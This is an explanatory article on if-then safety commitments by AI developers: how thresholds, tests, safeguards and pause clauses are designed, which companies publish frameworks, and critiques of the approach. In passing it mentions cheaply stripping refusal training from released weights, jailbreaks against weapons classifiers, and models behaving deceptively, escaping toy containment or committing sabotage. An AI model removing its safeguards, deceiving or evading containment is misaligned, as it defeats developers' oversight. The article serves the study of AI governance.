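# If-then commitments in AI safety: what they promise, how they are designed and whether they are kept

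## What an if-then commitment is

An if-then commitment is a promise about how a developer will handle an AI model that may not exist yet. In its standard form, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model's release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set out this form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs research institute. A company can make such a commitment voluntarily, and a regulator could impose the same terms by law. AI companies have published these promises since 2023 in documents with various names, which can all be called "safety frameworks".

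If-then commitments cover capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the three most common as help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. People disagree sharply about when models will have such abilities, but a conditional promise does not require them to settle that first.

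### Terms the rest depends on

Companies write these promises for frontier models, the most advanced systems of their time. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes these models as large, general-purpose systems that are trained on vast datasets and serve many applications.

Training such a model produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. They can also undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and Karnofsky points to experiments in which researchers did this cheaply to one of Meta's Llama models. Safeguards therefore come in two kinds. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of a model, and security measures protect the weights from theft. A developer that publishes its weights, creating an "open model", gives up the security measures and, with current technology, most of the deployment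 safeguards.

Deployment means putting a model to use, either publicly, by releasing it to customers, or internally, by letting the company's own staff use it. Internal deployment can start well before a public release and can continue without one. A promise that covers only public release leaves a company free to use a dangerous model internally. Under the original proposal from the nonprofit METR, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer that could not stop its model from helping with bioweapons would have to keep it from its own staff as well.

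An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it has the knowledge or skill to help with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses, often by trying to get past its safeguards. An if-then commitment needs evaluations to check whether a model has the abilities described in the "if", and red-teaming to check how strong the protections required by the "then" are.

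### The five pieces, in one example

The main example in Karnofsky's primer is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Suppose a company adopts his version of the promise.

Its first part is the **threshold**, the capability that triggers the promise. Karnofsky also calls this a tripwire. In this example, the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person, through back-and-forth conversation, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. A company would have to define this before anyone could tell whether a model had reached the threshold.

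The company then needs a **test** for the capability. The most direct one would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can responsibly run that experiment. Companies have to use stand-ins instead, most commonly questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be much help in building a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could help, because answering exam questions is easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. Companies can therefore act when results suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for clear proof. The gap between the result that triggers action and the capability itself is called the safety buffer.

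The example has two **safeguards**. The company may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined person from getting weapons advice from it, and it may store the weights only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. Both safeguards describe a result, and how to achieve it and show that it has been achieved must be worked out separately.

If the tests come back positive in March and the security team needs until October, the **pause clause** covers the seven months in between. In Karnofsky's version, the company may not deploy or even store the model until it can meet both conditions. He adds that this probably means halting further development once there are warning signs. That makes sense, because the company could otherwise accidentally train a model it isn't allowed to keep.

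The last part of the commitment is its **exceptions**. If, in June, a rival with no such promise came close to building a more capable model, an escape clause of the kind Karnofsky describes would let the company stop adhering to its commitment. METR's earlier version set more conditions. The company would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

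A commitment can work without exceptions, but the other four pieces depend on one another. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, set thresholds and listed possible safeguards, but it left the company to decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each threshold. An outsider who learned that a model had reached a threshold could not have worked out from the document what the company had promised to do.

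The "if" has also been looser in practice than on paper. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because a model had triggered an early warning, or because they could not rule out that further testing would put it over a threshold. Neither reason required a finding that the model had the capability. The condition they applied was closer to "if we cannot show that the model lacks X", which is more cautious and leaves more to judgement.

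### Where the form came from

The practice came slightly before the name. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, was advising several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies, "scaling" being the industry's word for building ever more capable models. METR defined such a policy as one that states which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. METR listed five components. The first four were limits, protections, evaluation and response, which match the first four pieces above. The fifth was accountability, or ways for others to check that the developer does what it promised. METR discussed the exception for reckless competitors separately, in a passage on how the whole scheme might fail.

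Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's explanation appeared. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said that perhaps the most notable part of the policy was its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. Six weeks later, in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive told governments meeting in Britain that each level of the policy had an if-then structure, and credited the Alignment Research Center, METR's parent organisation at the time, with the original suggestion. He estimated that, over three months, he had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy and a co-founder had spent half of theirs.

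Karnofsky credits the term to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by a large group of scientists, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, that circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on major AI companies to promptly lay out "if-then" commitments, stating the specific safety measures they would take if specific "red-line capabilities" appeared in their systems. They wanted the commitments to be detailed, open to independent scrutiny, and a stopgap until regulation was complete. METR and Amodei likewise presented the company policies as a first step towards regulation.

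### The published frameworks

Three frameworks come up more than any others. One is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which began with a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions from 1.0, in September 2023, to 3.4. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause with version 3.0, in February 2026.

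OpenAI's if-then commitments are in its Preparedness Framework, first issued in December 2023 and rewritten in April 2025. It has two thresholds for each kind of risk. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum capabilities a model would need for that harm to occur. The September 2025 version covers misuse by people, the automation of AI research, and misalignment (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions).

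METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: these three plus Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, the Canadian developer Cohere, the coding start-up Magic, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compared the companies' triggers, still used that figure in July 2026.

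Twelve frameworks do not make twelve complete if-then commitments. METR also recorded which elements each document contained:

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
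| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |

Only six companies had every element in the table: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. METR read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the change of February 2026. All twelve companies promised safeguards of some kind, and the missing elements mostly concern what triggers the safeguards and what the company will halt if they are not in place. A tick in the table shows only that a company addressed a subject, not how firmly it committed itself.

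Six other developers had promised a framework by agreeing to the commitments of a 2024 summit in Seoul, some of them after the event, but had not produced one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them as 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published a framework nor promised to, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

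Publishing a framework is also no longer purely voluntary. Since January 2026, a California law has required frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish one (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides.

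### Pauses, red lines and computing-power rules

An unconditional pause stops development now, whatever the tests show, while an if-then commitment lets development continue until a model nears a threshold and stops it then only if the safeguards aren't ready. A company that prepares well might never pause. Some early readers feared that METR was offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that could be made to hold worldwide. METR revised its page in response in October 2023, noting that its staff held varying views on the question. METR thought the protections needed for a model that could cause human extinction were so far beyond present ability that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause. Such a commitment would closely resemble an unconditional pause, except that the pause would begin only once the capability appeared.

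A red line, in the sense of a flat prohibition, rules something out regardless of what safeguards are in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists red lines separately from if-then commitments and defines them as boundaries on capabilities, impact or types of use. Bengio and colleagues, however, used "red-line" for the capabilities that trigger a conditional promise. The top level of Meta's framework is summarized as "stop development", which sounds like a prohibition. But in the passage that METR reproduces, Meta commits to stopping only if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. This is an if-then commitment because better safeguards would lift the ban.

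Legislators have mostly preferred a trigger that is easier to measure, the amount of computation used in training. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A developer can estimate this before training begins, without a difficult test of what the model can do. But computation is an input, which regulators use as a proxy for capability, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts it. A fixed threshold also becomes a worse proxy over time. Only a handful of models exceed the American threshold today, but analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would bring in many models that are no longer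 near the frontier.

California uses the two kinds of trigger in sequence. Computing power and revenue together determine which developers must publish a framework. In the framework, each developer must describe the capability thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the state lets developers choose those thresholds.

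## When a conditional promise is the right tool

Supporters made the case for if-then commitments in 2023 and 2024, before anyone had much experience keeping one. There is now a record to compare with their claims, though much of it comes from one company, Anthropic, writing about its own policy.

### Risks that suit the form

A conditional promise works best for harm that is severe, sudden and preventable. An engineered pandemic is the standard case. By the time anyone noticed that a model had helped to start one, better filters would be no use, so the safeguards have to be in place first. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky adds that preparing in advance may be necessary if dangerous capabilities could emerge quickly while the safeguards take a long time to develop. A company that could build adequate safeguards in a week would have little need to promise them two years ahead.

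Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments are a poor fit for risks that build up over many smaller incidents. If AI-written scams became a little more common every month, for example, no single test of a model would show when the problem had become intolerable, and companies and police could learn from each wave of scams. He suggests that noticing such problems and reacting to them may work better than committing to a response in advance.

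Even for a sudden danger, the promise has to do enough good to outweigh its drawbacks, and that depends partly on facts outside the model. Karnofsky notes that tight controls on materials and on DNA synthesis (making genetic material to order) might prevent people from building biological weapons even with expert advice. A model with the same capability would then need weaker safeguards. The drawbacks also depend on how the model is released. A company that sells access to its model can add filters and go on selling. For an open model, the only reliable safeguard may be not to publish the weights, which gives up benefits that Karnofsky considers especially large. He argues that some risks might justify restrictions on a closed model without justifying a ban on open release.

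A promise also covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. Karnofsky's partial answer is that some safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, help against many threats, probably including some nobody has identified yet.

### What the promises achieved

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it listed four ways it had hoped the original would work and judged how each had turned out. The company was assessing its own policy while replacing it, so it had reason to present the old policy both as worthwhile and as needing to change.

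Anthropic hoped to put pressure on itself. If a model can't launch without safeguards, the people who want to launch it have a reason to get them built. According to Karnofsky, this also helps with planning, because a company that expects to reach a threshold in a certain number of years can work back from that date to decide how many people to assign to filters and security. Anthropic reported that the pressure led it to develop better classifiers to meet its ASL-3 standard, the third of its AI Safety Levels. These programs screen what users type and what the model answers, and block material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it called a reasonable cost.

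An outsider can't tell how much of this Anthropic would have done anyway. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the new policy, Zvi Mowshowitz counted the stronger safeguards as good news but called the improvement modest.

The pressure also depends on the safeguards being achievable. Anthropic had left its levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, but it expected them to involve protection against the most capable state hackers. According to a report it cites by the research institute RAND, security of that standard is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A company can't meet such a requirement just by working harder. It can stop, change the promise, or find reasons to think that its model hasn't reached the threshold. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams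 and Freund list the temptation to do the last of these among Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

Anthropic's second hope was that rivals would copy it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies have since introduced similar classifiers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way this copying happens. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

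A push from the British and South Korean governments helped spread the frameworks, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. But Williams and Freund worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will treat its 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own.

Imitation was also supposed to give regulators a tested prototype. Karnofsky's example timeline, from 2024, began with a year or two of voluntary experiments. Formal industry standards and outside audits would come next, then regulation based on whatever had proved practical, perhaps from about 2026. The laws arrived roughly on that schedule. Both Anthropic and GovAI's researchers trace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers partly to the company frameworks. But Anthropic describes the common requirement as a duty to create and publish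 a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is much less than a tested trigger tied to a tested safeguard.

Anthropic had also hoped for help with safeguards that no company could provide alone. It expected that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, the danger would be clear worldwide and governments would coordinate. In February 2026 it reported that government action had been slow, that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to win much support at the US federal level.

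The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026) reported in June that the company wanted developers to establish a way to slow or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. Anthropic warned that slowing down alone could backfire. In September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Amodei has also welcomed White House steps towards an incident hotline with China. Anthropic's February verdict on governments now looks somewhat too gloomy. Still, companies could have adopted controls and audits without a president's involvement. Anthropic wanted help with problems such as keeping out a foreign intelligence service, which an accord on how companies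 run themselves doesn't solve.

### Agreeing that the condition has been met

The remaining hope, that thresholds would create consensus about risk, is central to the case for conditional promises. Karnofsky presented them as a compromise between people who think a dangerous capability could appear at any moment and people who think it may never appear. The first group can expect important safeguards soon, while the second can expect companies to do little more than run some tests. Transformer called the approach "worldview-agnostic" because no rules take effect until there is evidence that they should. Until then, companies only have to make a plan and test their models regularly.

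This works for getting people to sign, but it doesn't settle what happens when the test results arrive, because the signatories agreed only that the capability would matter if it appeared. If a model does very well on a set of biology questions, someone who was worried from the start will say that the condition has been met. A sceptic can reasonably reply that a high score is only weak evidence, and they are back to much the same argument they had before they signed.

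Something close to this happened at Anthropic. The company found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but acknowledged that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

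The same evidence was therefore enough to justify a company's own safeguards but too weak to persuade others. A company that already takes the danger seriously can act on a suspicion, at least when the safeguards are affordable, but persuading a doubtful competitor or legislature takes much stronger evidence. There may be no threshold that serves both purposes, because it would have to come early enough to leave time for safeguards and late enough for the danger to be obvious.

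Drafters can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance how to treat an unclear result. The promise could require developers to apply the safeguards when they can't rule the capability out, as some did in 2025. But this cautious version could place a heavy burden on sceptics even if the danger never came, because models may become good enough to fail the "rule it out" test without ever becoming dangerous. The original promise would have required little of them in that case. Some sceptics would still sign the cautious version, but fewer than the original argument suggests.

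Karnofsky also claimed that a promise would help the people who design evaluations by giving them a definite question to answer, namely whether a model is close to the threshold. That benefit is more secure, because evaluators can learn from even an inconclusive trial which kind of evidence they are missing. Collecting that evidence can still be slow, though, and Anthropic found that more powerful models were available by the time its laboratory studies finished.

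### Who has to prove what

One of the earliest detailed objections to if-then commitments is that they put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Andrea Miotti's *Taking control*, written for the 2023 AI summit in Britain, argues that responsible scaling policies treat AI as safe until someone shows that it is dangerous. He points out that society expects companies in other high-risk industries to provide evidence of safety before they proceed. He also objects that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and that no authority enforces its promise.

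Miotti proposes that developers using more than a certain amount of computing power be required to show that they are keeping the risk of human extinction below an acceptable level. Above a higher limit, only a single international institution could develop AI. He recommends setting the higher limit at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, so it would prohibit companies from building any model those laws cover.

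Parts of the objection have weakened since he wrote. Miotti assumed development would continue until auditors had clear evidence of a dangerous capability, but Anthropic acted in 2025 without such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that company frameworks commonly require an analysis of the remaining risk, or a safety case, after safeguards are in place. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use, which is close to what Miotti wanted. Under most frameworks, however, the company itself judges whether the argument succeeds.

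His complaint about who decides how much risk is acceptable is harder to answer, and Karnofsky largely accepts it. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and that developers should face stricter rules than they would choose for themselves. This is a reason not to leave the promise to companies, but a regulator could keep the conditional form and set the threshold and the acceptable level of risk itself.

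Moving the burden of proof would change what happens after an unclear result, but it would not make the tests any better. If Anthropic's biology trials couldn't show that a model was dangerous, they couldn't show that it was safe either. Under Miotti's rule, an unclear result stops development, while under a purely voluntary policy the company decides whether to continue. Which is preferable depends on how bad it would be to halt a harmless model compared with continuing to build a dangerous one. Someone who thinks that human extinction is a real possibility within a few years would readily choose the halt. Amodei, who considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable, weighs the same uncertainty against the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states will develop it first.

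### What the effort displaced

In 2023, people who wanted governments to act on AI risk could ask for immediate limits, or for promises that would apply later if models proved dangerous. Immediate limits include legal liability for harm, licences for developers, a temporary ban on new data centres and a cap on computing power. Much of the AI safety field's talent and money went into conditional promises and the evaluations they required.

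After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, critics within the field called the years spent advocating if-then commitments a serious mistake. They argued that no government had adopted a true if-then rule and that nobody had worked out how to connect a capability test to a law. Direct limits had attracted more political interest, including a California bill on developers' liability and calls from members of Congress to halt data-centre construction. The critics thought advocates should have spent those years telling policymakers plainly that AI might cause a catastrophe.

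Defenders of the conditional approach concede that there has been far less political will to slow AI down than they had hoped, and that some of the original aims now look out of reach. But they argue that campaigns for an immediate pause have done worse, while testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards has at least changed what companies do and shaped the laws that did pass. They also doubt that the promises diverted so many people from other work, since work on evaluations started earlier and is useful without any promise attached. Estimates of how much work was diverted are very rough. One critic first said that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 was oriented around its policy, then revised the estimate to 15 or 20 percent.

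The disagreement between supporters of conditional commitments and supporters of direct limits is partly about what counts as success. Neither approach had done much by early 2026 to slow the growth of AI capabilities. If the aim was to get developers to test and protect their models, the conditional approach has achieved more. Nobody can know what the same people and money would have achieved if they had been used to pursue direct limits.

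The two approaches are also more compatible than they seemed in 2023. In November 2026 Amodei, whose company had published the first conditional policy, proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. He still rejects a general pause, but a speed limit controls development much more directly than a promise to add safeguards at a threshold.

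Waiting for a trigger may also make it harder to stop. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) gives several reasons. More capable AI is worth more money, so companies will lobby harder against a halt. It may also speed up AI research so much that a small group could continue in secret. And a developer that has spent years protecting its lead will be under pressure to judge the risk favourably when the time comes. Dickens is writing about plans to pause once AI reaches human level, but the argument applies to any promise whose trigger lies far ahead. He also raises an important counterargument, that a later pause could be politically easier because the public already dislikes AI and would probably dislike it much more if it took people's jobs.

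### The promises nobody wrote in 2020

In *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, Dickens argues instead that companies should act as if they had made the promise a cautious person would have made in 2020. He suggests three triggers for a pause: an AI model behaves in a way that looks deceptive or misaligned, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or shows some ability to act as an agent. Models have now done, or nearly done, all of these things. He therefore thinks companies should stop until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have fully implemented them. In his view, a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause, even if there is doubt about whether models have strictly met each condition.

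The exercise is weakened by hindsight. Dickens chose the triggers after seeing what models could do, while people writing in 2020 knew much less and might have chosen others. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Anthropic says that these abilities brought new risks, but ordinary businesses now pay for them, and "some ability to act as an agent" would be far too broad a trigger for catastrophic risk. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the evaluations and safeguards of the time could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. The proposed condition for resuming is also demanding. Safety researchers may never agree on what safeguards are enough, and the pause would then never end.

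The argument still identifies a real danger. One reader of the piece compared it to the frog in slowly heating water, because people get used to each new capability and stop seeing it as a warning. Companies revise their own thresholds, and they also bear the burden when a model reaches one. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company revised a threshold because it learned something or because it got used to the danger. Drafters can make this easier by recording why they chose each trigger. If a company chose a threshold for agents because they might carry out a cyberattack unaided, it has to explain why that worry no longer applies when it later wants to raise the threshold.

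### Cases for a different tool

If a safeguard is easy to implement and useful whatever the tests show, a company can adopt it without a trigger, which would only delay it. Other safeguards depend on research that hasn't succeeded yet, so a company can't responsibly promise to have them ready by the time a capability appears. For these, Anthropic now sets public goals with target dates. It says these are not hard commitments, but that it will grade its progress openly.

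Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal that the company met early. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's restrictions. The method had to do at least as well against the company's chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic was moderately confident of doing this by 1 January 2027. It completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September.

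So a company can set itself an effective deadline without a conditional promise, although in this case Anthropic chose the goal, judged the result and would have lost only some reputation by missing it. A fixed date also doesn't move if models become dangerous early. If one had become dangerous in March, the target would still have been January. A conditional promise would bring the deadline forward, so it is useful to combine the two by setting a date for the research and a condition on releasing any model that needs its results.

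## Choosing the capability that triggers action

After deciding to make a conditional promise, a drafter has to write the "if". The early company frameworks are of limited help. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, found that the companies had published thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them. He did not blame them, since thorough research could have taken years, but he set out a method and six candidate thresholds of his own. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, and he led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

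### From a path to harm to a threshold

Choosing the capability starts with an account of how the harm could happen: who would do the damage, what they would have to do at each stage and what stops them today. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a risk model, while most AI companies call it a threat model. Ideally it would include every route to the harm, but the paper accepts that this is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology and suggests starting with a few important scenarios.

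The drafter then looks for the obstacle that AI might remove. For chemical and biological weapons, Karnofsky thinks that obstacle is the need for expertise. Few people have the necessary knowledge, and very few of those would want to use it for an attack. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make many more people capable of an attack. If controls on materials already stopped these people, a threshold based on advice would trigger burdensome safeguards unnecessarily.

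The drafter next identifies the ability that would remove the obstacle. Karnofsky usually describes it by comparison with a person, asking what could go wrong if a model had the skills of a certain kind of expert and many users could each run a copy. He pictures the model as a remote worker, who can write code and give advice but can't visit a laboratory. The comparison keeps the drafter from speculating about machines that can do anything, and it gives evaluators something to measure against. Where a model might far exceed any human expert, he uses a quantity instead, such as the rate at which the model helps people find serious software flaws.

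Finally, the drafter has to set the level by stating how much the model must help, whom it must help, and how much time and money that person has.

Many harmful abilities don't need a threshold. Karnofsky looks for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, even after society has begun to react. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their detection after the first incidents. He also wants abilities that could appear fairly soon and are described precisely enough for someone to design a demanding test for them.

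One threshold can sometimes serve as an early warning for several dangers. Karnofsky chose automated AI research because he expects models to master it sooner than research in fields such as robotics or surveillance, where automation could also be dangerous. Developers are likely to train their models for AI research, its experiments give quick results and little of the work is physical.

### The weapons adviser in numbers

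Setting a capability level involves choosing specific parameters. For the weapons-adviser threshold in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, these are a college education, about $50,000, six months and a better than 10 percent chance of success.

Limiting the threshold to people without deep expertise excludes specialists, who need less help. The budget excludes state weapons programmes, for which Karnofsky proposes a separate threshold. The 10 percent figure excludes models that give useful advice but whose users' attempts would still nearly always fail.

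A calculation with invented numbers shows what the 10 percent figure could mean. Suppose 20 people a year make a serious attempt, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success without AI. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. If all 20 use a model that raises their chance to 10 percent, the expected number rises to 20 × 0.10 = 2 a year, even though the number of attackers and their intentions haven't changed.

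A model that raised an attempt's chance of success to 9 percent would fall below a 10 percent threshold, yet with 20 attempts a year the expected number of successes would still be 1.8 a year. It can therefore be better to decide how much harm is tolerable and derive the threshold from that. If a government expected 20 attempts a year and would tolerate at most one success every ten years, the chance per attempt could be at most 0.5 percent, so a 10 percent threshold would be 20 times too high. If there were only one attempt every ten years, the same 10 percent threshold would allow about one success a century.

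The right level therefore depends on the number of attempts, which an AI company is badly placed to know. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies understand their models and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on malicious actors. The number of attempts may also change once a model is available. If better odds attracted twice as many attackers, the expected number of successes would double again, to four a year.

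Comparing the risk before and after can also mislead. In the example the risk rises a hundredfold, but if it was negligible to begin with, it may still be negligible. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The period over which harm is counted matters too, since 12 months would suit a company's business cycle but miss a weapons project that takes several years.

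### Capability, risk or computing power

If the level of harm is what matters, a company could write its promise in terms of risk instead of capabilities. Other industries set limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

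A risk threshold sets a limit directly on the likelihood and severity of harm. It also expresses different dangers in the same units, so a company is less likely to tolerate much more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Because the company has to choose the limit in advance, it can't see an estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

The estimate is the weak point, because there is little data from past incidents and much of the calculation rests on expert judgement. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low number, and the uncertainty makes a low number easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate different stages of an attack, so that each assessor can less easily see how their answer affects the final decision. A regulator would still have to examine each estimate, and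 perhaps make its own.

Two years later, this problem remains. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and found no consensus on the best available methods. The European Union's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods without defining them. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify most of the ways their systems might fail, but a general-purpose model has too many uses and settings for its developers to do the same.

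Legislators have mostly preferred computing power as the trigger. It is easy to forecast and check, but it is only a rough proxy for capability, which is itself only a rough guide to the harm a model might cause. Koessler and colleagues would use computing power as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination and some basic precautions, but not to decide whether a release may go ahead.

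Capability thresholds are practical because evaluators can test for an ability much more reliably than they can estimate a risk, and outside evaluators can repeat the tests if the company gives them access. But a model's abilities are an imperfect guide to its danger, because harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, whether they can get the model and how well society is defended. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. This can produce thresholds that are too strict, or that allow very different levels of risk in different domains.

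They recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. This is sensible as long as people treat the risk estimate as only one consideration. In the weapons example, a plausible change in the number of attempts moved the acceptable level from 0.5 percent to well above 10 percent. The calculation is still useful because the company has to write down an assumption that others can challenge.

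Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and existing limits vary too widely to settle this. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits from different industries and countries ranging from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit. A company that sets its own threshold is also deciding how much risk is acceptable, even if it never states a number.

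### What the thresholds cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. The table sets its thresholds beside the ones Karnofsky proposed in 2024.

| Domain | Karnofsky's proposal, 2024 | Anthropic's threshold, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical or biological weapons | Advises a college-educated non-specialist as well as a human expert would, giving a substantial chance of success | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a potentially catastrophic weapon |
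| Advanced chemical or biological weapons | Raises several moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 | Replaces the rare world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon |
| Cyber operations | Raises a moderately resourced state programme to the technical level of the top intelligence services | None |
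| Software vulnerabilities | Dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable new flaws or ways to exploit them | None |
| AI research | Does all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeds up progress compared with 2022–2024 | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress |

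Karnofsky's list also includes a large increase in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, which Anthropic's does not. Only Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later catastrophe more likely through sabotage.

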